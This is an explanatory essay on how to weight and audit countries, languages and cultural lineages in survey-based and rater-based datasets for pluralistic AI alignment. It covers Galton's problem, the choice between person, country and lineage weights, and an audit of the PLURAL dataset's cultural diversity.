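# Sampling cultures fairly in datasets and evaluations for pluralistic alignment

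## Background: why related cultures are not independent data points

Pluralistic alignment is the effort to make AI systems reflect or serve the differing values of many people and groups, rather than one average. Developers of language models often merge many people's judgments into a single preferred answer or score, which hides disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three aims for a system that preserves disagreement: presenting the range of positions people hold on a contested question (Overton pluralism), answering faithfully from one stated perspective (steerable pluralism), and giving answers in the proportions found in some population (distributional pluralism). In their example, if half of a city's residents want a broad expansion of car-free streets, a distributionally pluralistic model should favour one about half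 the time.

All of this requires data on what people value, which researchers get in two ways. Some use social surveys to build a survey-based benchmark, which compares a model's answers to survey questions with the answers people gave. GlobalOpinionQA, for example, contains distributions of opinion for each nation. Others recruit people, called raters, and collect their ratings or preferences in an annotator-based dataset. For PRISM, released in 2024, participants from many countries talked with language models and scored the replies.

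People who build datasets for pluralistic alignment usually group answers by country, language or cultural region and treat each group as a separate case. But these groups are not independent observations, because cultures resemble each other through common descent and borrowing. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Countries share ancestors, neighbours, empires and religions, so data from twenty countries may contain only as much information as data from far fewer independent ones.

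### Tylor's tables and Galton's objection

On 13 November 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor read a paper to the Anthropological Institute in London, at a meeting chaired by its president, the statistician Francis Galton. Tylor had spent years collecting the rules of marriage and descent among some 350 peoples, and he wanted to persuade mathematicians and natural scientists that one could study social institutions by counting. He tabulated the customs and looked for "adhesions", his term for customs that occurred together more often than expected by chance.

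Two of the customs show how Tylor reasoned. In one, a husband may not look at his wife's parents or speak to them. In the other, a parent takes a name from the child, as when the Bechuana of southern Africa called the missionary Moffat "Ra-Mary", father of Mary. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), Tylor counted fourteen peoples with both customs, where chance might have produced four. He also found the naming custom in twenty-two cases where the husband lived with his wife's family, against an expected eleven. *Nature* (6 December 1888) reported his explanation, with the Cree of Canada as the example. The husband is a stranger in his wife's house until a child is born. Because the child belongs to the family, the father gains standing through the child, and his parents-in-law begin to speak to him. From many such tables, Tylor concluded that societies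 had generally moved from maternal to paternal systems, and that institutions had followed one another "independently of difference of race and language".

Tylor had already assumed that independence when he calculated how many overlaps to expect by chance. In round numbers close to his, 45 of 350 peoples keep the avoidance rule and 30 name parents after children. If each people came by each custom separately, we would expect the two together in 45 × 30 ÷ 350 cases, or about four. The fourteen observed cases would then be very strong evidence of a connection, since chance would produce that many less than once in a hundred thousand trials. But suppose, for illustration, that ten of the fourteen descend from one people who already had both customs. Those ten record a single event, and counting them once leaves 341 peoples, 36 with the avoidance rule and 21 with the naming custom. The expected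 overlap is now a little over two and the observed overlap is five, which chance would produce about one time in eighteen. Tylor's account of the Cree household might still be correct, but the table would no longer be strong evidence for it.

This was essentially Galton's objection. Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2018), in *Parasites and politics*, explain his point that traits cultures derive from a common source are duplicate copies of one original, so they cannot count as separate outcomes of a cause. The institute's journal printed Tylor's paper in 1889, with Galton's remarks on page 270 of the same volume as *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*, which is why some writers date the problem to 1888 and others to 1889. The problem got its name later, and Raoul Naroll, an anthropologist who proposed some of the first statistical remedies, was using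 that name by 1961.

### Three causes of resemblance

Galton and Tylor were disagreeing about why cultures resemble each other, and there are three answers to keep apart.

Cultures can resemble each other because of common descent. Tonga and Tuvalu are more than 1,500 kilometres apart in the Pacific, but they have similar languages and customs because both inherited them from a Polynesian population of more than a thousand years ago. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) gives this example and a more recent one, in which settlers from England, France, Spain and Portugal brought institutions, norms and values to the Americas, where countries still resemble the ones that colonised them. The second example is more troublesome for AI datasets, because a dataset that includes Britain, Canada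 and the United States may look geographically broad and still contain a good deal of repetition.

Cultures can also become similar through diffusion, the spread of a trait from one society to another by contact. Japan took its script and much of its Buddhist and Confucian learning from China, partly through Korea, although Japanese and Chinese belong to unrelated language families. A researcher who looked only at ancestry would count the two countries as independent, which is wrong for a large part of their culture.

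Finally, societies may respond alike to similar conditions without having copied anyone. Tylor preferred this explanation. He found the custom of naming a father after his child among both the Bechuana and the Kasias of India, and took this as a sign that similar domestic arrangements had produced the custom independently. More recently, researchers have used the similarly rugged terrain of Zambia and Tanzania to explain part of the similarity in their levels of economic development.

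The Zambian case also shows how hard the causes are to separate. Zambia and Tanzania are neighbours, so they share terrain and climate and have had every opportunity to borrow from each other. Bromham and colleagues point out that neighbouring societies share features such as growing-season length and river density, which affect how people feed themselves and move about. Distance on a map therefore reflects both contact and environment. The distinction between these causes matters a great deal when testing whether a condition causes a custom, because separate responses to the condition are the evidence, while descent and diffusion are the rival explanations. It matters less to someone who only wants an average. If one country's answers help to predict its neighbour's, for whatever reason, the neighbour adds less than a full observation.

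### What a linked answer is worth

A household survey shows how much less information related data points can provide than independent ones. Suppose a pollster wants to know what share of a town's adults watch television every evening, and interviews both adults in each of 100 two-person households. If the two adults in a household always answered alike, the second interview would add nothing, and the 200 answers would be only as informative as 100 independent ones. If they agreed no more often than strangers do, the survey would be as informative as 200 independent answers.

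In most households, the two adults' answers are neither independent nor always the same. If s² is the variance of a single answer and r is the correlation between the two answers from one home, the average of two independent answers has variance s²/2, while the average of two answers from the same home has variance s²(1 + r)/2. The 200 answers are therefore only as precise as 200/(1 + r) independent ones, or about 133 when r is 0.5. For a share near one half, a pollster who treats all 200 answers as independent will report a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 3.5 percentage points. The actual standard error is 4.3 points when r is 0.5 and 5 points when the two adults always agree.

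The pollster's average would come out right over many repetitions, and the only mistake is placing too much confidence in it. An analyst who counts related cultures as separate makes the same mistake, and the harm is greater when the question is whether two traits are linked. *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents*, a paper on spurious correlations in cultural data, explains that two unrelated traits are more likely to be strongly correlated if both spread geographically than if both change at random. Claessens and colleagues measured the effect by simulation. They generated data for 236 nations on two causally unconnected variables, gave nearby or related nations similar values on each, and ran an ordinary regression that ignored this similarity. Such a test should report a false link about 5% of the time. It did so in as many as 77% of the simulated datasets when neighbours were strongly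 alike, and in 36% when nations with shared ancestry were.

Overrepresenting one lineage can also bias an average. Suppose a dataset covers twenty countries, with twelve from a single lineage and the other eight spread evenly over four more. In the twelve, 70% of people agree with some statement, compared with 40% in the eight. Weighting every country equally gives an average of 58%, while weighting every lineage equally gives 46%. Collecting more answers in each country would not close this gap, because sampling error does not cause it. The 58% figure is the exact mean of those twenty countries, and it misleads only if someone presents it as a figure for human cultures in general.

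The two harms can occur separately. If a sample has exactly two countries from every lineage, its average does not lean towards any lineage, but an analyst who treats the countries as independent will still overstate how much is known. When a sample is unbalanced, widening the margin of error does not correct the skewed average.

Bromham and colleagues argue that leaving relatedness out of an analysis is itself an extreme assumption, even if cultures change so quickly and borrow so freely that no family tree of nations deserves much trust. It implies that a trait measured in the Netherlands is no more likely to resemble the same trait in Belgium than in Zimbabwe. If a value has changed so fast that shared history no longer affects it, related countries will not cluster on it, and analysts can check whether they do. This argument seems right, but it shows only that some estimate of relatedness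 is better than none, and leaves open which estimate to use.

### The values survey, the map and the language family

The Integrated Values Survey (IVS) is one of three reference points that come up constantly in work on culture and AI. It combines data from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, two long-running programmes that interview samples of adults in many countries, using a largely common set of questions about religion, family, work and politics. Its breadth makes it a natural source of human answers to compare with a model's.

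The Inglehart-Welzel map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, plots countries by their answers to such surveys. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from survival values, which prioritize economic and physical security, to self-expression values. The map groups countries into cultural zones, such as Protestant Europe, Latin America and a Confucian zone.

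The zones cannot serve as a ready-made list of independent cultures. The Confucian zone contains China, Japan and South Korea, whose main languages belong to three separate families, so it reflects a good deal of diffusion. Claessens and colleagues also found strong evidence that countries' positions on both axes of the map follow shared cultural descent. Countries sit together on the map partly because their people gave similar answers, so sampling by zone to study those same answers is somewhat circular.

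A language family is a group of languages that linguists have shown to descend from one ancestor. The evidence comes from comparative linguistics, which Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2021) describe in *From Text to Thought* as comparing languages to determine, among other things, how they evolved. Researchers often use language families as a stand-in for cultural ancestry because parents pass on language along with much else, and because good family trees of whole cultures are scarce. The stand-in is imperfect because a people can adopt a conqueror's language while keeping its own religion and kinship rules, and because a language tree would not show what Japan borrowed from China.

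### How far AI research has taken up the problem

Countries are already the most common unit in research on pluralistic alignment. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 studies on pluralistic alignment and neighbouring topics that were public by 14 October 2026, and found 29 that clearly stated both what the model should do and whose preferences it should match. They sorted these 29 studies into 38 placements, since one study can pursue several aims. Of these, 17 concern countries or regions, 14 concern subgroups such as age or gender groups, and 7 concern a whole population.

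In their review, Wu and Bodhwani caution that people within a country disagree, that linguistic and religious communities cross borders, and that country, language and values are not interchangeable proxies for culture. They also ask for honest reporting of uncertainty where a subgroup has few respondents. These concerns are about how well the data describe each group separately. Their scheme includes countries and subgroups but not the links between countries, and a larger sample cannot supply those links. Another thousand interviews in Belgium would make the Belgian figures more precise, but would not make Belgium any less similar to the Netherlands.

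AI researchers are not the only ones who treat related cultures as independent data points. Claessens and colleagues reviewed fifty highly cited cross-national articles on cultural values and found that only 8% included at least one analysis that controlled in any way for dependence between nations. Recent articles were no more likely to include one than older articles. Researchers who borrow survey questions from that literature will find few examples in it of how to handle this dependence. By contrast, many comparative anthropologists now treat related societies much as biologists treat related species. They use phylogenetic comparative methods, which are statistics that use a family tree to account for resemblance by descent.

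## Deciding what the dataset should represent

Overlap between related countries undermines some uses of a dataset but not others, depending on what the builder wants the dataset's average or score to describe. This target may be living people, a fixed list of countries, or human cultures in general, and each requires different weights.

Builders do best to decide what a dataset should represent before they collect any data. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) argue in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* that developers tend to collect "cultural data" without saying what they are aligning a model to, and that they should first set out their intention, their working definition of culture and their criteria for success. Deciding first also matters for a practical reason, because researchers who interview 500 people in each of twenty countries can weight the answers by population afterwards,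 but they can't use weighting to represent a lineage that the survey never reached.

### People, listed countries and cultures in general

To estimate what share of the world's adults agree with a statement, a developer should count every adult equally by weighting each country's answers in proportion to its adult population. Wu and Bodhwani write such an average as the sum of the groups' averages, each multiplied by the group's share of the population. Shared history does not bias this figure, since each person's answer still counts even if people agree because their ancestors belonged to the same church. Relatedness between countries affects only the figure's precision, and only when some countries have to stand in for others. For example, answers from ten closely related countries are a poor basis for estimating views in an eleventh that has little in common with them.

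A claim about a fixed list of countries is narrower. Reporting that a model matches public opinion better in Sweden than in Bulgaria, or that its average score over thirty named countries is 0.6, implies nothing about any other country. The only sampling error comes from the choice of respondents within each country. The average needs no correction for the similarity of Sweden and Norway, because that similarity is part of what it describes. The builder can weight countries equally if the claim is about the typical country on the list, or by population if it is about the typical inhabitant. However, a claim that wealth or religion explains the scores does need to account for similarities between countries, even within the list, because the countries then serve as separate tests of a hypothesis, as they did in Tylor's tables.

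The target is human cultures in general when someone concludes that most societies value family loyalty above honesty to strangers, or that language models cope badly with unfamiliar cultures. The countries in the dataset are then a sample of the ways of life that people have developed. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how many of these developed separately, not on how many people follow each one. Linguistic typologists, who compare the world's languages, face the same problem. Macklin-Cordes and Round (2022) explain in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* that typologists want to learn about human language itself, so they have to account for similarities that come from shared descent or contact. Weighting for this target means counting each lineage equally, rather than each country or person, or using a finer measure of relatedness.

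This last target is also the hardest to define. Macklin-Cordes and Round point out that language families surely have older connections that current methods cannot recover, and that the whole world may effectively be one contact area. No set of cultures is fully independent, so lineage weights approximate an average over a population that nobody can list.

Whatever the target, the figures for each country have to be right before anyone decides how much each country should count. *Guide to Using Weights and Sample Design Indicators with ESS Data* (Kaminska, 2020) describes countries where the European Social Survey (ESS) picks addresses at random and then one person at each. Someone who lives alone is then twice as likely to enter the sample as someone in a two-adult household. In Austria, weighting for unequal chances of selection and for non-response lowers the estimated share of people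 who never use the internet from 19.5% to 16.6%.

### One survey, three averages

In an invented example, settlers from Arland founded Brennia and Corvia two centuries ago, and the three countries still share a language and a religion. A fourth country, Dorun, has no known connection with them. Researchers survey adults in each country on whether grown children should support their parents.

| Country | Adults | Agree | Person weight | Country weight | Lineage weight |
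|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arland | 150 million | 80% | 75% | 25% | 16.7% |
| Brennia | 20 million | 70% | 10% | 25% | 16.7% |
| Corvia | 10 million | 60% | 5% | 25% | 16.7% |
| Dorun | 20 million | 30% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| **Average** | | | **73%** | **60%** | **50%** |

All three averages are correct. Of all the adults in the four countries, 73% agree. Average agreement is 60% across countries and 50% across lineages. But presenting the 73% as a tendency of human societies would be misleading, because it mostly reflects the size of Arland's population.

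A builder who weights by lineage must also decide how to divide each lineage's weight among its countries. The table divides the lineage's half equally among its three countries. Dividing it by population instead raises the lineage's average from 70% to 78% and the overall figure from 50% to 54%. Either way, the result comes from only two lineages, which is very little evidence about human cultures in general, however many people answered.

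### What each kind of pluralism needs

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) introduced the division of pluralism into Overton, steerable and distributional kinds. These describe how a model should handle disagreement but don't specify whose disagreement it is. Still, each kind fits some targets more naturally than others.

A distributionally pluralistic model of all the adults in the four invented countries should agree with the statement 73% of the time, which requires person weights. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear who the reference population should be for a general-purpose model. In their own tests they avoided this problem by comparing models with one country at a time, which requires no weights between countries. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of answers have identical proportions. The model Gemma's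 distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.33 before alignment training to 0.51 after it, and its distance from American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52.

They also guard against an error that a pooled comparison would miss. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose some option, and a model that predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second. The model's overall figure of 50% is correct, but its figure for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

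A fixed list of countries suits a test of steerable pluralism. Each country is a separate test, and weights matter only when someone averages the results. Suppose a model scores 0.9 when asked to answer as people in Arland, Brennia and Corvia would, and 0.5 for Dorun. Its average is 0.86 if people are weighted equally, 0.8 if countries are, and 0.7 if lineages are. Much of what helps a model with Arland will also help it with Brennia, so the lineage average is the best of the three for estimating how the model would do with a culture outside the test. For a product sold only in these four countries, the person-weighted average is more useful.

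Overton pluralism requires a model to present the full set of reasonable answers, and the choice of weights can affect which answers are in that set. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree", and one of the methods they propose is to require a minimum level of support in a survey. Suppose that 40% of people in Dorun give an answer that nobody gives elsewhere. That answer has 4% support when weighted by person, 10% by country and 20% by lineage, so a 5% threshold would exclude it only under person weights.

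A builder can avoid this by applying the threshold within each country and keeping every answer that passes in at least one. Relatedness then matters mainly for the budget, because a survey of Brennia will seldom turn up an answer that Arland lacked. Wu and Bodhwani found four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria, but all four used a whole population as the reference, without dividing it by country or subgroup. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, 1,208 people representative of the United States judged eight models on 60 questions. The models covered on average only 0.35 to 0.41 of the viewpoints, where 1 is full coverage. Because those viewpoints are American, a model could score 1 and still omit positions that are ordinary in Indonesia.

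### Who gains and loses influence

Any choice of weights is open to objection. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared the answers of ten language models with those of 50,116 European Social Survey respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. For each question, they divided the gap between a person's answer and the model's by the number of answer options and subtracted the result from one. They then averaged these scores across questions. They applied the survey's weights for age, gender, education and region within each country, but left out its adjustment for population size so that respondents in large countries would not drive the results.

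The European Social Survey's organisers recommend adjusting for each country's population size by default. The survey's *Weighting* page warns that without this adjustment, figures that combine countries may over-represent the smaller ones. The adjustment is the number of inhabitants aged 15 and over, divided by 10,000 times the number of respondents. Kaminska accepts weights without it for studying a single country or comparing countries, where the estimates are the same either way.

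Wightman and colleagues' decision to leave out the population adjustment affects figures that pool respondents across countries, such as the average score of Muslims or of graduates. It does not affect their widest gap between countries, the 0.09 by which Sweden's average score exceeds Bulgaria's. Without the adjustment, each country counts in the pooled figures roughly in proportion to its number of interviews, which was 2,865 in Italy and 685 in Cyprus, so countries still don't count equally. Greece, with 2,757 interviews, outweighs Germany, with 2,420, although Germany has about eight times as many people. Their reason for leaving out the adjustment is fair if countries are the units of interest, but applying it consistently would mean scaling every national sample to the same total.

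Weighting countries equally makes each person in a small country count for more. Iceland has about 400,000 inhabitants and Germany more than 80 million, so one Icelander would count as much as about two hundred Germans. This is defensible when the claim is about countries, which pass laws and negotiate as units, but it is hard to defend as a measure of what Europeans want. Equal country weights also help only those small groups that have their own state, such as Icelanders, and not minorities within a state, such as the Sámi of Norway. Wightman and colleagues themselves warn that a majority profile for each country will disregard minority perspectives within it.

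Population weights can leave minority views with little influence, as their opponents object, but how little depends on how a model uses the weighted answers. If 4% of people hold a view, a model that reproduces the distribution will express it 4% of the time, but one that always gives the most popular answer will never express it. Part of the objection is therefore to keeping only the most popular answer, which is a separate choice from the weighting.

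Sorensen and colleagues describe a remedy that gives everyone equal weight. In a jury-pluralistic benchmark, a chosen group of people, the jury, rate each response, and a formula combines their ratings. One family of formulas raises each rating to the power 1 − α, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/(1 − α). With α at 0 this is the ordinary average, and as α grows it approaches the lowest rating. Suppose nine of ten jurors rate one response 0.9 and the tenth rates it 0.1, while all ten rate another response 0.7. The ordinary average ranks the divisive response higher, by 0.82 to 0.7. With α at 2, the divisive response scores 0.5 and the other wins with 0.7. This protects the tenth juror whether that person belongs to a small country, a small faith or no recorded group. The weakness, which Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that people may use the rating scale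 differently. This is a particular worry when the jurors come from different cultures.

The strongest complaint about lineage weights is that they give a Dane less influence than a Japanese person merely because other countries speak languages related to Danish. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 respondents from each of thirteen countries: Japan and twelve countries with Indo-European languages, including Denmark. If each language family gets equal weight, a Danish respondent counts one twelfth as much as a Japanese one. Whether a Dane also has less influence per inhabitant depends on how the builder divides the Indo-European share. If the twelve countries get equal parts, Denmark's six million people have a twelfth of the influence of Japan's roughly 120 million, so each Dane has more influence than each Japanese person. If the share is divided by population, and the twelve countries have 400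 million people between them, each Dane has about a third as much.

Lineage weights are appropriate for measurement but hard to justify for setting how a model behaves towards everyone. A typologist who treats Danish and Swedish as partly the same evidence takes nothing away from Danes, because the result is an estimate, not a vote. But a developer who trains a model on lineage-weighted preferences is deciding how much each person's wishes will shape a product that all of them use. This seems unfair, because belonging to a culture related to a neighbouring one is no reason for a person's wishes to count for less.

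### Copies of options and copies of people

A principle from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, seems to support lineage weights. The principle, called independence of clones, requires that adding a near-copy of an existing option not change whether some other option wins. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) illustrates it with a group choosing between a Chinese restaurant, which 52% prefer, and an Indian one. Someone then proposes treating the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split evenly, giving each floor 26%, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48% under a rule that counts only first choices.

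Adding a near-copy of an answer can also help that answer win. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer X to answer Y, and a developer adds a clumsier paraphrase of Y, which everyone ranks just below Y. The Borda rule scores each answer by the average number of rivals it beats per ballot. X beats both rivals on 60% of ballots, so it scores 1.2. Y beats its paraphrase on every ballot and X on 40% of them, so it wins with 1.4.

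This matters for language models because developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between pairs of answers and a reward model learns from those choices to score answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that under idealised conditions the standard method ranks answers exactly as the Borda rule does. It adds that the number of variants of an answer reflects how developers sampled and filtered the candidates as much as what people prefer. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard method is sensitive to near-copies and that giving similar answers less weight removes this sensitivity. In a small test where models wrote and rated the answers, adding copies shifted the standard method's scores much more than the weighted version's.

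The arithmetic of the remedy applies exactly to countries. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) includes a rule that gives each class of duplicates the same total weight and divides it equally among the members. With Arland, Brennia and Corvia as one class and Dorun as another, this rule produces the lineage weights in the table above. But Berriaud and colleagues designed their method for news feeds, where a few operators can flood the discussion with variations on one message, and similarity is a sign that somebody has manufactured support.

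The analogy fails for people. Adding a second floor does not make a restaurant more popular, but a second person who wants to eat there does add to its support. Democratic voting rules normally satisfy anonymity, meaning that swapping two voters' ballots leaves the result unchanged, so no voter can weigh more than another. The counterpart of clone independence for voters is false-name-proofness, the requirement that nobody gains by taking part under several accounts. This protects against one Dane voting twice, but it gives no reason to discount Danes and Swedes who agree, because they are separate people.

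Equal country weights make the average depend on where borders are drawn. If Arland split into three equal states whose people gave the same answers as before, the country-weighted average would rise from 60% to 67%, while the person-weighted average would stay at 73%. Four of the thirty countries that Wightman and colleagues studied were republics of Yugoslavia in 1990, and under equal country weights they would together have four times the weight of an undivided Yugoslavia. Independence of clones is therefore a good argument against equal country weights, but person weights satisfy it as well as lineage weights do.

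Discounting similar people makes sense in one case, when their judgments are evidence about a fact. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that AI developers might depart from anonymity where some evaluators influence others, since their judgments are then not fully independent. If ten raters who learned medicine from the same textbook all call an answer accurate, they may be repeating one author's error. The argument is much less convincing when the ratings express what people want, because a preference learned from parents or neighbours is still just as much a person's own.

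A rule can also reward breadth of support for its own sake. *Fair Decisions through Plurality (2025)* describes a crowdfunding platform that gives larger subsidies to projects backed by people from different social groups than to projects backed by similar people. A developer who wants answers that are acceptable across cultures could reasonably do the same, but would be measuring how widely an answer appeals across them rather than how many people prefer it.

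### Matching weights to purpose

The table assumes that the builder has already corrected each country's own sample.

| Purpose | Target | Weights between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce how often people in a region, or the world, give each answer | Living people | Adult population |
| Set default behaviour for everyone who uses a model | Living people | Adult population, with a combining formula that protects those it serves worst |
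| Present the range of reasonable answers | Living people, country by country | None; apply the support threshold within each country |
| Test whether a model can answer as people in named countries would | Fixed list of countries | None if each score stands alone; equal or by population for a single score, with the choice stated |
| Estimate how common a value is among human cultures, or how a model would do with a culture outside the test | Human cultures in general | Equal by lineage, or by a finer measure of relatedness |

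## Auditing which cultures a dataset contains

Choosing weights presupposes that the builder knows who is in the dataset, and a count of countries doesn't show this. Twenty countries may come mostly from one language family, and a dataset with raters from 75 countries may get two fifths of them from only two. An audit brings out such concentrations before anyone computes an average. It has five steps:

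1. List every country and language, with the number of raters, survey respondents or test items that each contributes.
2. Assign each country to the family of its main language and to a cultural zone on the Inglehart-Welzel map.
3. Work out each family's and each zone's share of the total.
4. Convert each set of shares into an effective number of groups.
5. Compare the shares with the target, and note which regions and families are missing.

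The list should record people as well as items. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, audited SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 factual questions, and found that 2.70% of the questions, or about 117, came from one rater's interest in Colombian founding dates. In a tally by country, the test would appear to cover Colombia well. The same audit shows the value of comparing shares with a target. English prompts made up 76.3% of 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, while English speakers make up an estimated 25.9% of the world's internet users.

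The effective number of groups is the number of equally represented groups that would be as diverse as the observed mix. If the groups' shares are p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + …). The sum in brackets is the chance that two items drawn at random from the dataset, with replacement, belong to the same group. With four equal groups, that chance is 0.25, so the effective number is 4. If one group has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the chance is 0.52 and the effective number is about 1.9. Ecologists use the same formula for species, and political scientists use it for parties in a parliament.

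Other measures give small groups more weight. *Whispers of Many Shores* (Feng, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses Shannon entropy to score the mix of cultures among the simulated experts its system consults. Entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the groups, and raising 2 to that power gives another effective number. For the lopsided example, it is 2.6 instead of 1.9. Either measure is reasonable, as long as an auditor names it and uses it throughout.

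Neither measure gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cultures that would estimate an average as precisely as the dataset does. That number also depends on how similar related countries are on the question asked.

### PLURAL's twenty countries

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) describe a dataset that suits a worked audit because they chose its countries by an explicit rule meant to ensure cultural diversity. They started from the Integrated Values Survey (IVS), whose 2017–2022 round has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. They used language models to turn respondents' answers into about 500,000 training examples, each with a question, a reply the respondent would prefer and one they would reject. The first release covers 20 countries, with 100 respondents from each.

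Five of the twenty countries (Brazil, India, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe) were already in the study because the researchers had used them to test their method. They chose the other fifteen one at a time, each time drawing from the cultural zone with the fewest countries chosen so far and breaking ties at random. The table shows the result, with the family of each country's main language added.

| Cultural zone | Countries in PLURAL | Family of the main language |
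|---|---|---|
| African-Islamic | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe | Turkic (2), Niger-Congo (1) |
| Catholic Europe | Czechia, Portugal | Indo-European (2) |
| Confucian | China, Japan | Sino-Tibetan (1), Japonic (1) |
| English-speaking | Canada, New Zealand, United States | Indo-European (3) |
| Latin America | Brazil, Venezuela | Indo-European (2) |
| Orthodox Europe | Bosnia and Herzegovina, North Macedonia, Russia | Indo-European (3) |
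| Protestant Europe | Germany, Iceland, Sweden | Indo-European (3) |
| West and South Asia | India, Malaysia | Indo-European (1), Austronesian (1) |

Eleven of the twenty countries are in European or English-speaking zones. Only Zimbabwe is in sub-Saharan Africa, and it was one of the five chosen beforehand. None are in the Middle East or North Africa.

The sample looks almost perfectly balanced by zone. Four zones have three countries each and four have two, so the squared counts add up to 52, and the effective number of zones is 20² ÷ 52, or about 7.7 out of a possible 8. The sample is much less balanced by language family. Fourteen countries have an Indo-European main language, two have a Turkic one, and the other four each have a family to themselves. The squared counts add up to 204, so the effective number of language families is about 2.0. These figures are calculated from the published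 list of countries and do not appear in the PLURAL paper.

The drawing rule guarantees the score of 7.7, so the score is not independent evidence of diversity. After eleven draws every zone has two countries, and the last four draws must go to four different zones. The result is always four zones with three countries and four with two, which is the most even division of twenty countries into eight zones. Chance affects only which zones get a third country. Together, the European and English-speaking zones could have ended up with eight to twelve countries, and ten on average, so their total of eleven is unremarkable.

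The two effective numbers differ because zones and language families group countries differently. The map spreads PLURAL's fourteen Indo-European countries over six zones, separating Portugal from Brazil and Germany from the United States. It also puts China and Japan together, although their languages are unrelated. Grouping the same twenty countries by another unit gives a different result.

| Unit | Groups in PLURAL | Largest group | Effective number |
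|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 20 | All equal | 20 |
| Main language | 17 | English (3 countries) | 14.3 |
| Cultural zone | 8 | Four zones with 3 countries each | 7.7 |
| Language branch | 9 | Germanic (6 countries) | 5.7 |
| Language family | 6 | Indo-European (14 countries) | 2.0 |

The row for branches splits Indo-European into its Germanic, Slavic, Romance and Indo-Aryan branches and leaves the other families whole. This is a useful compromise between counting whole families and counting countries. A whole family can be too coarse a unit. The ancestor of the Indo-European languages is several thousand years old, so a shared family is weak evidence about what Icelanders and Indians now believe. Counting Canada and the United States as separate cultures, however, ignores their recent common origin. The rows give a range for the number of independent cultures, and none of them is the true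 number. A builder who publishes only the most flattering figure leaves out most of what an audit can show.

A few of the language family assignments are debatable. Kazakhstan also has many Russian speakers, and English is an official language in Zimbabwe. Counting both countries as Indo-European would lower the effective number of families from 2.0 to 1.5. India is Indo-European by majority, since about three quarters of Indians speak an Indo-European language at home, although fewer than half speak Hindi. Reasonable changes to the list therefore leave the effective number of families at around two or below.

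The tally by language also describes the survey respondents, not the dataset's text. Agarwal and colleagues generated every example in English so that differences between countries would reflect values rather than wording. This suits their purpose, but a developer who needs training text in many languages should count PLURAL as English only.

### How the map's zones decide the result

Half of the map's eight zones are European or English-speaking, although only about a seventh of the world's people live in them. Drawing equally from every zone therefore gives those societies about half the places in any sample. The sampling rule worked as designed, and the imbalance comes from how the map divides the world into zones.

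The African-Islamic zone has the opposite problem, because it groups very different countries together. Kazakhstan is a mostly Muslim country in Central Asia that was part of the Russian Empire and then the Soviet Union. Zimbabwe is a mostly Christian country in southern Africa and a former British colony. They share a zone because their survey answers are similar, not because of common ancestry or contact. Once the rule has drawn Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which are neighbours with closely related languages, it counts the whole zone as well covered.

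The effective number depends heavily on the zone boundaries. If an auditor merges the four European and English-speaking zones into one and separates Central Asia from sub-Saharan Africa, PLURAL's countries fall into six groups, with eleven countries in the largest. The effective number for the same countries then drops from 7.7 to 2.9.

The IVS also limits which cultures a draw can include. The European Values Study, one of its two parts, covered 36 of the 92 countries and territories. Only four of the 92 (Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe) are in sub-Saharan Africa, a region of nearly fifty countries and more than a billion people. A country drawn at random from the African-Islamic zone will therefore usually be in Central Asia, the Middle East or North Africa. Agarwal and colleagues point out that their method could cover all 92 countries. This would add many cultures that the first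 release lacks, but the sample would no longer be even across zones and would instead reflect the survey's dense coverage of Europe.

The IVS also includes units that are not countries. Northern Ireland appears separately from Great Britain and has 447 respondents, while nearly every other entry has at least 1,000.

### What countries, languages and zones hide

The best argument for using countries as units is that their values differ. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which of five countries a respondent came from, using only their answers to value questions. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But the five countries were Brazil, India, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, which differ in almost every respect. The test does not show that a classifier could tell Kazakhs from Kyrgyz or Swedes from Icelanders, and it is for similar pairs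 like these that it matters whether including the second country adds anything.

The classifier can also be highly accurate even when people within each country disagree widely, because it combined answers from 41 groups of questions, and many small differences can add up to a reliable guess. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies that leaned towards opposite ends of the Inglehart-Welzel map's two axes, traditional versus secular and survival versus self-expression. In every country, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four possible combinations, and a single average for the country leaves out this variation.

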